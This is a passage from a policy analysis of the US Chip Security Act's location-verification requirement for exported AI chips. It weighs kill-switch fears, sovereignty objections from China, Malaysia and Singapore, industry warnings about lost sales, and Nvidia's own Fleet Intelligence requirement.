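Cotton's original Senate bill still contains the study clause, which is the critics' strongest piece of evidence. The combined defence bill had not been published as of 4 December 2026. Its final text will include the clause if negotiators return to the 2025 Senate wording, but not if they follow the later House drafts, which omit it.

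### Why critics expect disabling to come later

The idea of disabling chips is older than the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarises two proposals from January 2024. RAND, a research organisation, described chips that could do only a certain amount of processing before the user had to renew the licence, and limits on which other chips a chip could connect to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed similar controls that would also have users report data about their processing to the manufacturer.

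A renewable licence would work as a kill switch even if nobody could send the chip a shutdown command. The chip would stop once it used up its permitted processing, so the licensor could switch it off by refusing to renew. By contrast, the owner can fail a ping without losing any computing power.

Bill Foster, who later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, also started with a more ambitious plan. In early May 2025, he told Reuters about a forthcoming bill that would direct regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act's main requirement does not include the start-up restriction. Foster says Nvidia gave a private assurance, but Newsroom America's account of it covers tracking, not the start-up restriction.

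Some advocates of location verification have presented it as a first step. IAPS wrote that it "could unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators" and discussed combining it with other controls. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, treats tracking and remote disabling as a single policy and calls it an enormous transfer of power to America. That would be a fair description if the United States adopted both measures, but it does not fit a ping alone.

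To turn a ping into a kill switch, someone would have to write firmware that made the chip stop or slow down unless it had permission to run, and then install it on the chips. Nvidia already supplies its chips' firmware, so it could attempt this with or without a location check. The check would add a list of chips that had failed it and a regular exchange of messages through which a later system might grant or refuse permission. These would make a kill switch easier to use, and perhaps easier to propose, but Commerce would still have to order one and a company would have to build it.

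## Would it offend other countries' sovereignty and drive buyers away?

Under the Chip Security Act, the United States could keep checking on a chip for years after a foreign company had bought it and installed it in its own building. The sovereignty objection is that a state should not keep checking on equipment that others own, on their soil, without their consent. American trade groups also predict that buyers who dislike the check will get their chips elsewhere. Either claim could be right without the other. A government may resent the check and still want the chips, and a company that doesn't care about sovereignty may buy elsewhere because the paperwork takes too long.

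### Whose consent is missing?

A company that buys a chip can read the terms and refuse the sale. The government of the country where the chip ends up isn't a party to that sale, and it may not be involved in checking the chip's location by ping either. A landmark server in Singapore could time replies from chips in southern Malaysia with no checking equipment in Malaysia, whereas an American official who wanted to visit a Malaysian data centre would normally need Malaysia's cooperation. Pings therefore make it easy to bypass the local government, even though they disclose little about the chip's owner.

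Relying on physical inspections would give host governments more say, but it would cost more. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's report on location verification. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

Supporters can answer that the United States already claims authority over these chips. An export licence limits where a chip may go, and moving it on without permission breaks American law even if the owner is in another country. On this view, the check only enforces a restriction the buyer has already accepted. But without such checks, American officials often need the host government's help to find out whether anyone has broken the restriction, and pings would make them less dependent on that help. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,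 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that American chips could come to look like "tools of extraterritorial regulation", meaning a way to apply one country's law inside another. Washington could meet much of this objection by getting host governments to agree to the checks first.

### China's complaint

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator demanded documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts to support its claim that Nvidia could track chips and disable them remotely, and it mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access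 or control them remotely.

Unnamed experts are weak evidence for a claim about a chip that engineers could take apart and test. The suspicion about American intentions was better supported. Five days after the summons, a senior US official said the government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to locate, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

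Chinese state media then widened the complaint from security to ownership. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, published after mid-August, raised "data sovereignty" and asked whether people truly own the American products they buy. It also exaggerated by claiming that the bill included provisions for a remote kill switch, when Cotton's Senate text ordered only a study.

Beijing's next reaction was much less specific. In July 2026, when the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills looked likely to go into the Senate's defence bill, Chow quoted Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington. Liu rejected "negative content about China" in the legislation, accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned of damage to global supply chains. The quoted remarks covered all three bills and did not mention tracking,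 so it is hard to tell how much Beijing minded the location checks.

China is the controls' main target, and it also wants its companies to use Chinese chips. According to CSIS, Beijing used earlier American controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that even the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China did not appear to be changing that policy. If Chinese buyers turn to domestic chips, location checks may be only a very small part of the reason.

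CSIS treats the H20 dispute as an early example of embedded security features provoking a backlash. But Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, so Beijing may have been reacting only to a suspicion and a proposal. Critics could fairly say this shows how easily trust is damaged, but it could also mean that Beijing would have complained whatever was in the chip.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have said

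Malaysia and Singapore are better guides to how other buyers might react. In November 2026 both came under new American rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to them. Martin reports that the rules also cover Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and that BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five countries. The Malaysian and Singaporean ministers who responded were talking about these rules and smuggling, not the Chip Security Act, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about location checks.

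Malaysia had been under pressure for much longer. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then the trade minister, said the Americans wanted Malaysia to make sure that servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He also stressed that tracking them would be difficult, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). That June, his ministry pointed out that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, but it offered to cooperate with any government that needed help with monitoring (Fortune, 2025).

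A month later, Malaysia introduced its own controls. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving advanced AI chips out of or through the country if the shipment might involve a restricted activity, according to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a guide by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The authorities then decide whether the company needs a permit. The ministry said it needed the measure to stop people from evading controls on American chips, although the wording applies to advanced chips from any country.

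By November 2026, Malaysia's government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). It also planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects so that they would comply with the American rules once Washington officially communicated them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

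On 1 December the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce those rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

Johari wanted the United States to share more of what it knew about chips in Malaysia, which is almost the reverse of the sovereignty objection. If both governments received the results of location checks, Malaysia would have some of the records it lacks, but buyers worried about privacy would have the added worry of a second government seeing the results. Malaysia's interest in monitoring also does not amount to consent to American monitoring, because the law it is considering would have the Malaysian government do the monitoring.

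Singapore has been similarly cooperative. In a statement on 16 November, the government said Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how AI chips were used there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*). His government also wants to secure "trusted access" to AI infrastructure under the new US restrictions (CNA, 2026, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

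Both governments have good reason to sound agreeable, because Washington decides whether their data centres get the chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 as a regional data-centre hub, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The two governments' statements suggest they would probably tolerate American location checks, but not necessarily welcome them.

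In November 2025, a year before the new American rules, Tengku Zafrul described a "neutral" policy under which Malaysian companies could use AI chips from both the United States and China, such as Nvidia's and Huawei's Ascend chips (Bernama, *MALAYSIA PRACTISES NEUTRAL, INCLUSIVE APPROACH TO AI CHIP ACCESS*, 2025). The policy would allow Malaysian companies to switch to Huawei, but it doesn't show that location checks would push Malaysia in that direction.

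### Why American companies expect to lose customers

On 21 July 2025, weeks after the bill was introduced, seven American trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They argued that nobody had tested the technology at global scale and that a mandate could undermine trust in American technology around the world. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study feasibility before Congress required anything.

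The association made the same prediction in its March 2026 statement, which DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* reproduces. Its chief executive, John Neuffer, said that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could erode trust in American chips and hold back exports of American AI technology. He gave no sales estimate and no example of a customer who had threatened to leave. He also objected to "on-chip mechanisms", although the text the House committee approved that month would accept audits and company statements as well.

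Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, better explains how a mandate might reduce sales even if the technology works. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Flynn accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location. But he argues that a government mandate would make Washington seem to be tightening its control over American AI products, and Chinese companies could then advertise theirs as "tracking-free".

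Flynn says allies' existing worries about American technology are unfounded, but a customer who wrongly believes a chip is spying on them may still refuse to buy it. He also objects that the version of the bill the House committee was about to consider raised the possibility of checks on what chips are computing. That objection applies only if the final text leaves room for such checks.

The evidence for the prediction comes mostly from other products. Flynn points to countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some of it from government use. CSIS compares chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly because its embedded software gives the United States some control, but also because of rising costs and a wish for more independence. These cases show that friendly governments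 sometimes avoid American products because they worry about American control. But a ping would give Washington much less power over a chip than these governments fear it has over the jet.

CSIS expects buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for alternatives. It suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from seeming more neutral, even without better technology. But this is an American forecast, and CSIS doesn't cite any foreign buyers who plan to leave because of location checks. It also doesn't name a European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's.

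### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

The industry has argued that location checks may not work and that customers will dislike them. On the first point, Bill Foster said that in private talks, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the bill's measures with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). MIT Technology Review, which interviewed him, noted that this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster had not asked why the company wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

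Foster trained as a physicist, so he could probably follow the technical discussion. But he is a cosponsor who wants the bill to pass, and his only evidence is his memory of the conversations. If he is right, the technical objection is weaker, but the commercial one still stands, because a company can know how to build a feature and still expect customers to hate it.

Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. A foreign buyer who feared that location checks would lead to further controls could reasonably cite this plan.

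### Could location checks increase sales?

Supporters of the bill expect it to help American exporters. If officials had better evidence that chips were staying where they should, they might approve more sales to countries where smuggling is a concern. Senator Cotton's office wrote in March 2026 that new anti-diversion methods would let companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets". In October 2025 it had suggested that American and Malaysian officials give priority customs clearance to advanced chips with such mechanisms. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the bill essential to spreading American AI technology abroad without helping adversaries.

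Some of the support for location verification comes from companies that would benefit directly. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, argues for using existing tools to enforce the export controls. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, and a mandate could create a market for it. Chipmakers have the opposite interest, because they would have to pay for the system and answer customers' complaints about it. Sales forecasts from either side carry little weight without evidence from buyers.

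Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the seller with customers in Malaysia, is willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helps get chips approved, which gives the bill's backers some support. But he also complained to Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". A location check would probably please these customers if it replaced some of that paperwork, but it would give them another reason to resent the Americans if it only added more.

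Customers who want to leave American suppliers also need an alternative. Flynn himself says American AI technology outperforms China's, though he says China's is increasingly competitive, especially in developing countries. In July 2025, according to Tang, a group of senior Democratic senators wrote that even the H20, a deliberately limited chip, gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. That comparison is more than a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

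Nvidia's chips are also in short supply. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that Nvidia makes neoclouds hand over a list of their customers, and how much computing capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. A company that accepts those terms seems unlikely to turn down chips because of a location check.

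### What Nvidia's own requirement does to the trust argument

Flynn's distinction between a supplier's tool and a government mandate became much less clear on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence to help with American export compliance. A Malaysian customer who fears being watched by the US government has little reason to feel safer if Nvidia rather than the government collects the data, especially when the software collects far more than a ping would.

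Nvidia could drop its own requirement if customers started to leave, while a law would be harder to reverse. A law could also offend governments that don't care what Nvidia puts in its contracts.

But customers who dislike Nvidia's requirement can buy chips from another American company, such as AMD. Switching wouldn't let them avoid the Chip Security Act, which would cover advanced American chips whichever company designed them. Still, if customers stay with Nvidia even though they could avoid its software by switching, it would be surprising if many of them gave up American chips altogether because of a check that reveals less than that software does.

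Nvidia presumably doesn't expect to lose many customers over the requirement. It may also have decided that losing a few would be better than more trouble in Washington, where it was under heavy scrutiny over chips reaching China. Either way, the company will now find it harder to argue that customers won't accept compulsory location checks.

### What sales evidence could test the predictions?

As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia had announced its requirement only four days earlier and had given no starting date, so it was too early to look for an effect on sales. Later sales figures will be easy to misread. In mid-November, more than two weeks before the announcement, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The country's data-centre industry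 was then worried about a smuggling investigation and possible American controls. Anyone who simply compares chip sales before and after the announcement could blame location checks for a slump that had already begun.

A better test would compare neoclouds that have to use the software with similar customers that face the same licensing rules but don't have to use it. If the first group bought fewer Nvidia chips and more from other suppliers, the industry's prediction would look stronger. Tenders in which buyers asked for chips without foreign tracking would be even more direct evidence, because they would show why those buyers were looking elsewhere.

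Nvidia's total revenue would be a poor test of whether location verification drives buyers away while demand for its chips exceeds supply. If one customer refused to buy because of the software, Nvidia could sell the same chips to another, and its revenue would hardly change. Cancelled orders and lost bids would reveal the problem sooner.

BIS could test the supporters' prediction with its licensing records. If location checks make exports easier, BIS should approve more applications, or approve them faster, when customers use the checks than when similar customers don't.
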